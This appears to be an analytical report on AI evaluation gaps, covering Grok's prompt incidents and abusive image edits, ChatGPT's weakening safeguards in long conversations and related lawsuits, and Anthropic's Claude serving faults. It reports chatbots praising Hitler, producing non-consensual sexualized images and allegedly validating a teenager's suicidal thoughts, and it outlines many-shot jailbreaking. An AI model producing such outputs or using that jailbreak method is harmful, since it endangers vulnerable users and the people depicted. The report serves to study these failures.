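xAI had already had trouble with Grok's prompt twice that year. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. The company reversed it once people pointed it out, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. Babuschkin concluded that the system was "working as it should", because users could see the prompt.

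On May 14 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how this was possible or why nobody noticed at first. The company promised three safeguards, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists:

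- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without a review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

None of these measures stopped the July fault less than eight weeks later. Willison noted after the apology that the instructions xAI blamed were not among the prompts on GitHub, so the public could not have spotted them. The software added them elsewhere.

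The review xAI promised after the May incident covered edits to Grok's prompt, as a safeguard against a rogue employee. According to xAI, an engineer's code change on July 7 altered Grok's instructions, apparently by accident, without anyone editing the prompt itself. Someone reviewing that code might have had no reason to think about Grok's opinions.

The monitoring team's slow response is harder to excuse. The update went live at about 11 PM, and xAI says it observed the bad replies the next morning. It then left the bot running for more than three hours, until 3:13 PM. The company attributed the shutdown to "increased abusive usage", so it may at first have hoped to fix the fault without turning the bot off. A team with authority to switch the bot off when it first praised Hitler would have prevented many of the posts.

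Because the line about political incorrectness was public, Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, was able to point it out to Fortune on July 8. But people reading a prompt can only guess how a line will affect the answers. The New York Times more usefully tested successive versions of Grok with the same political questions, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. xAI therefore routinely changed prompts to adjust Grok's politics.

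xAI continued to rely on prompt changes after the apology. Within days of Grok 4's release, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before it answered a controversial question. As Willison (2025) reported, xAI responded with a new line in the prompt that told Grok to give its own independent analysis. Nor did the company always publish changes promptly. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that instructions against misuse, apparently added in late August, became public only later.

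### The missing report and the Grok 4 card

As of July 2025, xAI had apparently published no evaluation report for any version of Grok. It released Grok 4 on July 9 without one. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. Grok 3 seems to have had no report either. When xAI described its refusal tests for a later model in November, it traced them back only as far as the Grok 4 card.

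xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the model's release. It covers two versions: "Grok 4 API", for business customers, and "Grok 4 Web", for consumers. xAI reports no test of the @grok bot, although it acknowledges in the card that political bias could affect public debate because X uses the model. It does not mention the July posts.

Some of the tests come close to the July fault, but none would have reproduced it:

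- **Harmful requests.** xAI wrote thousands of requests with clear criminal intent in six languages. Grok 4 answered almost none, even with jailbreaks. But the July users were mostly asking for opinions, which is not a crime.
- **Sycophancy.** A user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 scored 0.07, where lower is better. This measures whether the model gives up a fact under pressure, and not whether it picks up the tone of an angry thread.
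- **Political bias.** xAI asked pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. Another model then scored the difference in tone from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). Grok 4 averaged 0.36. Each question stood alone, without posts by other people around it.

The August card also shows how much xAI relied on the system prompt. The company describes explicit instructions in the prompt as its "primary safeguard" against deception and bias, and it found that a refusal policy in the prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. The good scores therefore apply to the model with a particular prompt. A few stray lines in the prompt had been enough to trigger Grok's extremist posts in July, but xAI gave no figures on how the scores change when the prompt does, apart from its finding that the safety instructions help.

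### What a test of the whole bot could have caught

No report from before July 7 could have described that night's update, but xAI could have tested the update itself. The company said in its thread that before connecting a new model to @grok, it already tested the whole system, including the special prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. If it ran these tests on the July 7 update, they missed a serious fault. More likely, it did not run them because the model had not changed. The fixes it announced included new "pre-release processes" for @grok, which suggests that it had found a gap in its existing ones.

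The easiest check is to have a program assemble the full text that the model would receive for a sample thread and compare it with the approved version before an update goes live. This requires no judgment about politics. The comparison would have exposed the appended instructions, which ran to more than ten lines, even if the bot's behavior had looked normal in testing.

xAI could also have replayed a fixed set of hostile threads through the updated bot. It did this after the incident, when it simulated the posts that had triggered the bad replies. Such a set doesn't have to be large if the fault is common. Suppose the updated bot gave a hateful reply to 2% of provocative threads. The chance that 200 independent test threads would produce at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. The real rate is unknown, but users needed less than a day to find many examples.

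A test of the model alone, however large, would have missed the problem. The danger came from the combination of the instructions, which were not part of the model, and other people's posts.

Testers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure, which was not simple at xAI because the company wanted a bot that would offend some people. In its revised prompts, xAI still encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them, but told it to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. A tester with those goals might have passed a rude or one-sided reply, but praise for Hitler would have failed under any standard, including xAI's own.

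### The image edits of late 2025

Grok caused another scandal around the turn of 2026. X had built image editing into the site, so users could ask Grok in a few words to alter a photograph of a real person. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexualized poses, and the resulting images spread on X.

Estimates of the scale come from outside groups. The research organization AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", of whom 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. The group used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, so the last figure is approximate, and some of the adults may have consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services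 Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. No court produced that figure, but even a small fraction of it would be a grave failure.

xAI had published its latest evaluation report only weeks earlier. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, the company describes a refusal test made up of single requests that violate its policy. It also names child sexual abuse material among the kinds of request that its input filters reject. xAI had therefore recognized the danger. But a test of whether a model refuses a written request says little about what an image editor will do with a photograph. A request to change someone's clothes may contain no forbidden word, and it becomes abusive because of who is in the picture and whether that person agreed.

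xAI (2025) also updated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on December 30, in the middle of the week that AI Forensics studied. The framework sets out how the company handles significant and catastrophic risks from its models. Frameworks of this type concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons, and a developer can follow one carefully while its product humiliates thousands of people.

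The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires X, as a large platform, to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that X published three annual assessments and did not consider Grok in any of them. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

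### What regulators have found so far

The UK regulator Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Despite these measures, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images after Reuters reporters said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

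Ofcom has yet to decide whether X broke the law. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, now covers only X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without making a finding on them. It had found that accounts could view some pornography on X without an age check, but said this was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected the problem. Ofcom plans another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a violation, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

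In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On December 3, Vergnolle described the Commission's investigation as still undecided. The UK's data protection regulator and authorities in other countries opened their own cases, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The EU has banned AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* traces the ban to the outrage over Grok.

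xAI gave a technical explanation of the July posts within four days, but the public still has no official account of what it tested before it let X users edit photographs. Outsiders must rely on regulators, lawsuits and leaks, and they can't tell whether the company didn't test for this misuse or tested for it and launched anyway.

xAI's later cards do little to fill the gap. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the company assesses malicious use, loss of control and three dangerous capabilities: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In the card for Grok 4.5, xAI states that the primary purpose is to detail what the model can do and where it is most useful.

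### Whether xAI could have foreseen the two failures

After the incidents in February and May, xAI knew that a few words in Grok's prompt could embarrass the company within hours. Nobody could have predicted that an update on July 7 would bring back a particular set of old instructions, but xAI should have expected another such failure, whatever the cause, and checked the full instructions each time it changed the software around the bot.

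The image edits were much easier to foresee. xAI and X launched the feature deliberately, and apps that "undress" people in photographs had been notorious for years. Earlier in 2025, xAI had also launched a "spicy" mode for its video generator, which Vergnolle cites as evidence that it was deliberately moving toward edgier material. Testers could have found the fault by uploading a picture of a clothed adult colleague who had agreed to the test and asking Grok to show them in a bikini, with no need for hidden code or an unusual thread.

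X announced restrictions within about ten days of Ofcom's first letter, so at least some of them were probably feasible before launch. No filter stops every abusive edit. Users vary their wording until something works, and a swimsuit advertisement is sometimes hard to distinguish from a sexualized picture of a stranger. These difficulties would explain a small, steady number of abusive images on a platform as large as X, but not a week in which more than half of the images in a large sample showed people in minimal attire.

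Vergnolle goes further and argues that the guardrails "were not missing by accident" and that the company removed them or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The small safety team and the spicy mode are consistent with this, but they don't prove what xAI's managers knew or intended. The narrower charge of negligence requires less evidence. An evaluation report for the image editor could have included a test of edits to photographs of real people, and either the result or its omission from the report would have warned readers before the launch.

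## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

ChatGPT's weakness was harder to find than the one in Grok's image editor, because it developed over many messages, while Grok's could be exposed with one photograph and one request. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards for people in distress "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange continues. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

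### The Raine lawsuit

On the day OpenAI published the post, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Sam Altman over their son's death. Edwards (2025) notes in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that the post came after The New York Times had reported on the lawsuit. OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone and wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update.

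Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT extensively. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him to take his own life, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in them. Citing his chat logs, they also claim that it validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that, if his death can be attributed to any cause, his own "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT at least partly caused the harm.

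OpenAI's August post doesn't settle this dispute. The company admitted a general weakness, but it did not say that it had affected Adam's conversations, or when its staff had discovered the problem. The date of discovery matters both to the claim that his use was unforeseeable and to whether OpenAI left something out of its earlier evaluation reports.

On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with similar suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge could take over. Coordination allows the plaintiffs to share the relevant documents that OpenAI must hand over in discovery. These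 could reveal what OpenAI's staff knew about long conversations and when. As of November 2026, no ruling on the merits or trial date had been reported.

In a later lawsuit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o coached her off her medication over about 25 days. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes these allegations as unproven and contested. OpenAI replied that she had used a model it has since discontinued. It withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on February 13, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced their own lawsuits against the company on October 14.

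### Why single-message tests can miss the problem

Each time the user writes, the software sends the language model the system prompt, the conversation so far and any notes from memory, because the model does not retain the conversation between messages. The model then continues that text. The same final message can therefore follow very different text, but a test of single messages covers only the case in which almost nothing comes before it.

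Suppose a school sets up a chatbot that may give hints on homework but never answers. A tester types "Just tell me the answer to question 7" a thousand times, and the chatbot gives only a hint each time. In real use, a pupil asks for a hint, then a slightly bigger one, and so on for forty messages. By then the chatbot has written most of the solution, and the last line adds little to its previous reply. So it gives the answer, although the pupil never asked as directly as the tester did.

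The chatbot's earlier replies are part of the problem, because a language model tends to continue the patterns in its text. Anthropic demonstrated this in April 2024 with a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. Its researchers filled a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added another harmful question. Models that refused after a few such exchanges often complied after a few hundred. A user in distress may build up a similar pattern by accident if the chatbot's answers get slightly worse each time.

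Warning signs are also harder to recognize in long conversations. A user may mention sleeplessness in one message, a breakup thirty messages later and hopelessness after that, and a filter that checks each message separately may flag none of them. OpenAI wrote in August that when its filters failed to block something, it was usually because a classifier had rated the content as less serious than it was.

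Memory extends the problem beyond a single chat. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that safeguards are harder to keep consistent when ChatGPT brings details from earlier conversations into a new chat. But a model with no memory may treat a worrying question as idle curiosity because it can't access what the user wrote the day before. OpenAI said it was researching how to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another.

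Even if a chatbot's safeguards don't weaken during a long conversation, they have more chances to fail. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer to one sensitive message in 1,000. Over 200 such messages, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If the rate rises to five in 1,000 for the second half of the conversation, the chance is 1 − (0.999^100 × 0.995^100), or about 45%. The chatbot would score 99.9% on a single-message test in both cases.

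Models also become worse at ordinary tasks when the instructions are spread over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When a simulated user revealed the instructions one piece at a time, average performance on six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message did almost as well as with the original instructions, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several messages. The models tended to make assumptions early and stick to them. The study didn't test safety, but a model that can't recover from an early wrong guess about a task may have similar trouble after misjudging a user's state of mind.

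### What the GPT-4o and GPT-5 cards covered

In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported a perfect score of 1.0 for self-harm in both text and speech. The test checked whether the model produced unsafe content, mainly instructions for self-harm, so a model can pass and still respond badly to a frightened person who doesn't ask for instructions. OpenAI did not state whether the test used single messages or longer exchanges.

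Human testers held longer conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI's outside red teamers, whose subjects included self-harm, worked in four phases, from single messages to spoken conversations in the iPhone app. However, OpenAI did not publish results by conversation length, and a "multi-turn" conversation may have only three or four exchanges. On emotional reliance, OpenAI warned that a model that remembers details about its users could create "over-reliance and dependence".

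A year later, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that its recent models scored so well on its standard test of forbidden content that the results were no longer informative. It therefore added a harder set, the Production Benchmarks. Its conversations resemble real use and, unlike those in the standard set, are "highly multiturn", meaning that they have several rounds of messages. The GPT-4o self-harm test was probably closer to the standard set, since it used the same measure and produced the same near-perfect results.

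The Production Benchmarks included self-harm. The version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used from August 15 scored 0.805 on requests for self-harm instructions and 0.874 on messages expressing an intention to self-harm, according to figures OpenAI published in October. The test was deliberately harder, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o. OpenAI gave only one score for each subject, so readers could not tell whether the model failed as often at the third message as at the thirtieth.

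OpenAI still had no published test of emotional reliance when it released GPT-5. It explained in the model's system card that such reliance was hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare, and that it was consulting clinicians about definitions and methods.

### How many users show signs of distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), OpenAI estimated how rare these situations are among users active in a given week.

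| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

heise online's *ChatGPT* applies the 0.15% to 800 million weekly users and arrives at 1.2 million. The article calls these conversations, but OpenAI's percentage is a share of users. The same calculation gives about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

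To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched real conversations for matches. Searching for something so rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 users in a million show signs of suicidal intent, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so counting the flags would give a rate of 0.23% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector produces false positives and that its estimates "may change materially", but did not publish the detector's error rates.

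The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell. They also don't show how many of these people received a bad answer. OpenAI estimated that an October 3 update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in real use by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health conversations and about 80% for emotional reliance. As with its figures on sycophancy, it didn't give the starting rate.

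### Test results before and after the October update

OpenAI published a supplement to the GPT-5 system card on the same day, with scores for the model before and after the update. A score of 1 would mean that no answer broke OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August 15 model | October 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
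| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |

The last two tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August model, and the company ran them on it later. The score of 0.273 is very low partly because OpenAI builds tests around cases that its existing models handle badly. The high later scores should be read with the same caution as GPT-5's sycophancy scores, because OpenAI used its guides to sensitive conversations both to train the model and to grade it.

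Clinicians also found an improvement, but a smaller one than the automated comparison did. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers on suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on other mental health problems. heise online found it unclear why OpenAI used GPT-4o for this comparison and the previous GPT-5 for the automated one. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of the answers, so even experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

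For long conversations, OpenAI built a new test set from real situations, choosing those in which failure was most likely. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". This is encouraging for such a hard test, but up to one failure in twenty is a lot when the subject is suicide. In the text, OpenAI gave no comparable percentage for the August model and said only that the October model was safer and that its safety held up better over long conversations. Nor did the text explain whether the 95% refers to single answers or whole conversations.

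OpenAI described its method more fully in the card for GPT-5.1, the next model. The hardest tests are typically very long conversations containing bad answers from older models, and the new model has to write the next reply. This lets testers study the weakness without waiting for a conversation to go bad. The tests measure whether the model can recover, but not how often it would have got into that position by itself, which depends on all its earlier replies. Replaying real conversations, a method OpenAI developed later, has some of the same limits.

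Researchers outside OpenAI have tested several companies' models in a similar way. For *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations in which an invented user's delusion grows over 12 messages, and ran them on eight models. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the replies that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never offered one. They performed worse when the user only hinted at a dangerous plan. But because the user's messages become more alarming as the conversation goes on, the study can't separate the effects of length and content. The conversations were also short compared with months of daily use.

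OpenAI has changed the product as well as the model. In September 2025 it began testing a system that can send a sensitive message to a different model mid-conversation. The system decides this for each message, and the switch is temporary, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user may therefore get answers from two models in one conversation, and a test of either model alone would not cover the combination. In May 2026 OpenAI announced further updates to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

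### Bing Chat and the case for an omission

Microsoft met a related problem in February 2023, two and a half years before OpenAI's statement, when it opened a preview of Bing Chat, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In a long session, the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and it was hostile to other users. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to answers outside the intended tone, and that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The company soon limited each session to five exchanges.

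After Bing, every developer had a reason to check whether a model's good behavior lasts through a long conversation, including OpenAI, which had supplied Bing's model. This was true even though Microsoft's explanation concerned tone and confusion and did not establish that safeguards against self-harm would weaken, and even though later models handle long texts much better. A tester can run the check with little effort by sending the same sensitive message at the start of a conversation, after 20 harmless exchanges and after 100, and comparing the replies.

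OpenAI could have run this comparison on GPT-4o in 2024 and published the result beside the perfect self-harm score. Without that result, or at least a note on the length of the test conversations, readers could easily have assumed the score applied to ChatGPT in general. But no pre-release test could have covered everything the lawsuits allege. Red teamers are not in crisis, and they can't reproduce in a few months how a lonely user might come to depend on a chatbot over a year.

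The GPT-5 card is harder to defend. OpenAI published it on August 7, 2025, 19 days before acknowledging the problem, and its sections on forbidden content and emotional distress did not mention it. In the August 26 post, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, which suggests that its staff knew this before the card was published. If so, OpenAI failed to report a known weakness, which it could have done by adding a sentence to the card.

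## Faults in how Claude was served, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers seemed to have become worse. Users complained again in March 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software. Anthropic eventually found three faults on each occasion, which it explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). According to Anthropic, the way it ran the models had changed, but the models had not.

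| Fault | Period | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to mid-September 2025 | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Most likely word dropped | Late August to September 12, 2025 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
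| Limit on answer length | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### The server faults of 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips designed by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own services or through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic wants all customers to get equally good answers, so it has to check each software change on every kind of chip.

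The earliest fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's software mistakenly sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that the company was preparing for a context window of one million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) These servers gave worse answers, and Anthropic did not explain why. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company balanced traffic sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. It was much rarer on the cloud platforms, where the share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

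On August 25 Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its Google chips. Claude occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* reproduces an early notice, apparently about this fault, in which Anthropic told users that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours. In its postmortem, Anthropic added that Sonnet 4 had produced corrupted output for several days longer.

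The last of the three faults came from a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Suppose Claude has written "The capital of France is" and calculates a 97% probability for "Paris" and tiny probabilities for thousands of other tokens. To save time, the software first picks out the most likely candidates and then chooses among them. If it loses "Paris" at this stage, Claude has to continue with something else, however sure the model was. The fault had a long history:

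1. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. One part of the calculation used less precise numbers than another, so the two could disagree about which token was on top. The engineers added a workaround.
2. In late August 2025 they rewrote this code to cure the disagreement, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.
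3. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the likeliest tokens, and for some combinations of model and number of requests handled together, the method returned completely wrong results.

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, its small model, and found user complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there as a precaution. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which was only slightly slower.

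### From a rate per request to a rate per user

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can affect a much larger share of people who use a coding agent, because they send many requests. The risk adds up as it does over the messages of a long conversation. If each request has an independent chance *p* of triggering the fault, a user who sends *n* requests meets it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

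| Requests sent | Chance at 0.8% per request | Chance at 16% per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 10 | 8% | 83% |
| 45 | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 55% | over 99.9% |

Anthropic found that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message routed to the wrong type of server. At the initial misrouting rate, 45 requests per person would be enough to produce that figure.

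Real requests were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too. This means fewer people are affected, but each has a much worse experience. Suppose 100 users send 100 requests each and 0.8% of them, or 80 requests, are misrouted. If the errors are independent, about 55 users will get at least one. If the errors come in runs of 20, at most four users will be affected, but each will get 20 bad answers in a row. Those users may well conclude that Claude has become useless, while everyone else finds it as good as ever. Anthropic did receive contradictory reports of this kind.

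Both rates are needed. An engineer who looks only at the share of requests affected will underestimate how many customers have a reason to complain, while the 30% figure includes people who got just one slightly worse answer in a month.

### Why the 2025 checks missed the faults

Before releasing a server change widely, Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system, and gives the change to a small group of users. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. Suppose it had tested Sonnet 4 on 500 coding tasks, of which the model normally solves 80%. At the initial misrouting rate, about four tasks would have gone to a wrong server. Even if that halved the model's success on them, its overall score would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and chance alone can easily move such a score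 by one or two.

Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes also hid the damage. If a stray Chinese character breaks a program, Claude Code may run the program, read the error message and repair the line. A benchmark that checks only the finished program will record a success, although a user would have seen the error and lost time.

When users complained, engineers often couldn't look at the conversations in question, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when staff may read them, especially if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. If a user only posted on a forum that Claude had been bad all week, engineers had little to examine. These are good rules, and this problem isn't a reason to drop them, but it makes tests that don't depend on reading users' conversations more important.

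Anthropic also had trouble linking complaints to causes. Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two because such changes were routine. Willison notes that complaints about declining models are often unfounded, so Anthropic had some reason to wait for better evidence. Still, complaints had begun in early August, and the company didn't open its investigation until late in the month.

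### The changes to Claude Code in 2026

The 2026 faults were in the product layer and did not affect Anthropic's API, so a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in March would not have found them.

The trouble began with a setting called effort, which controls how much work Claude does on a request, including how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high by default. Some users complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and on March 4 the company lowered the default to medium.

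Anthropic detected the loss of quality in its own tests, where medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this a good tradeoff. It explained the change in a message inside the product and later made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed at medium. Many of them thought Claude had become less intelligent, and on April 7 Anthropic reversed the change, which it now called "the wrong tradeoff".

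Some users suspected that Anthropic had lowered the default effort level to save money. Anthropic denied that the change was linked to a shortage of computing power, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said it was a response to users who thought Claude used too many tokens per task (Fortune, 2026). Lower effort would also have reduced Anthropic's costs, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Anthropic said in its postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models, but this is true only on a narrow reading, since it knowingly chose a somewhat less capable default in exchange for speed.

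The next fault was a bug in Claude Code. With every new message, Claude Code sends the model the earlier conversation, including the model's own reasoning, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper and faster, but after a long pause the cached text is gone and the model must process everything again. To reduce that work, Anthropic changed the software on March 26 to delete old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but the software repeated it on every later turn of the session, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning.

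For example, a programmer might ask Claude to correct how an online shop displays dates. Claude works out that it must leave one file alone because the billing system depends on it, and edits another. When the programmer returns from lunch and asks for a further change, Claude can still see its edits but no longer has its reason for avoiding the billing file, so it may now edit that file too. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The constant deletion of earlier reasoning also meant that the cached text no longer matched, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance unusually fast.

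This bug got through code reviews by people and by AI, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic called a "corner case". But Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, but leaving a session idle over lunch or overnight is probably not very rare. A test that resumed a session after an hour and then sent several messages could have exposed the fault.

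Staff might have noticed the bug in their daily work if they had used the same software as customers, but many were using versions built to test new features. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterward, it ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

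The last change came out with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Anthropic knew that this model wrote at length and believed that this helped it solve hard problems. To shorten its output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

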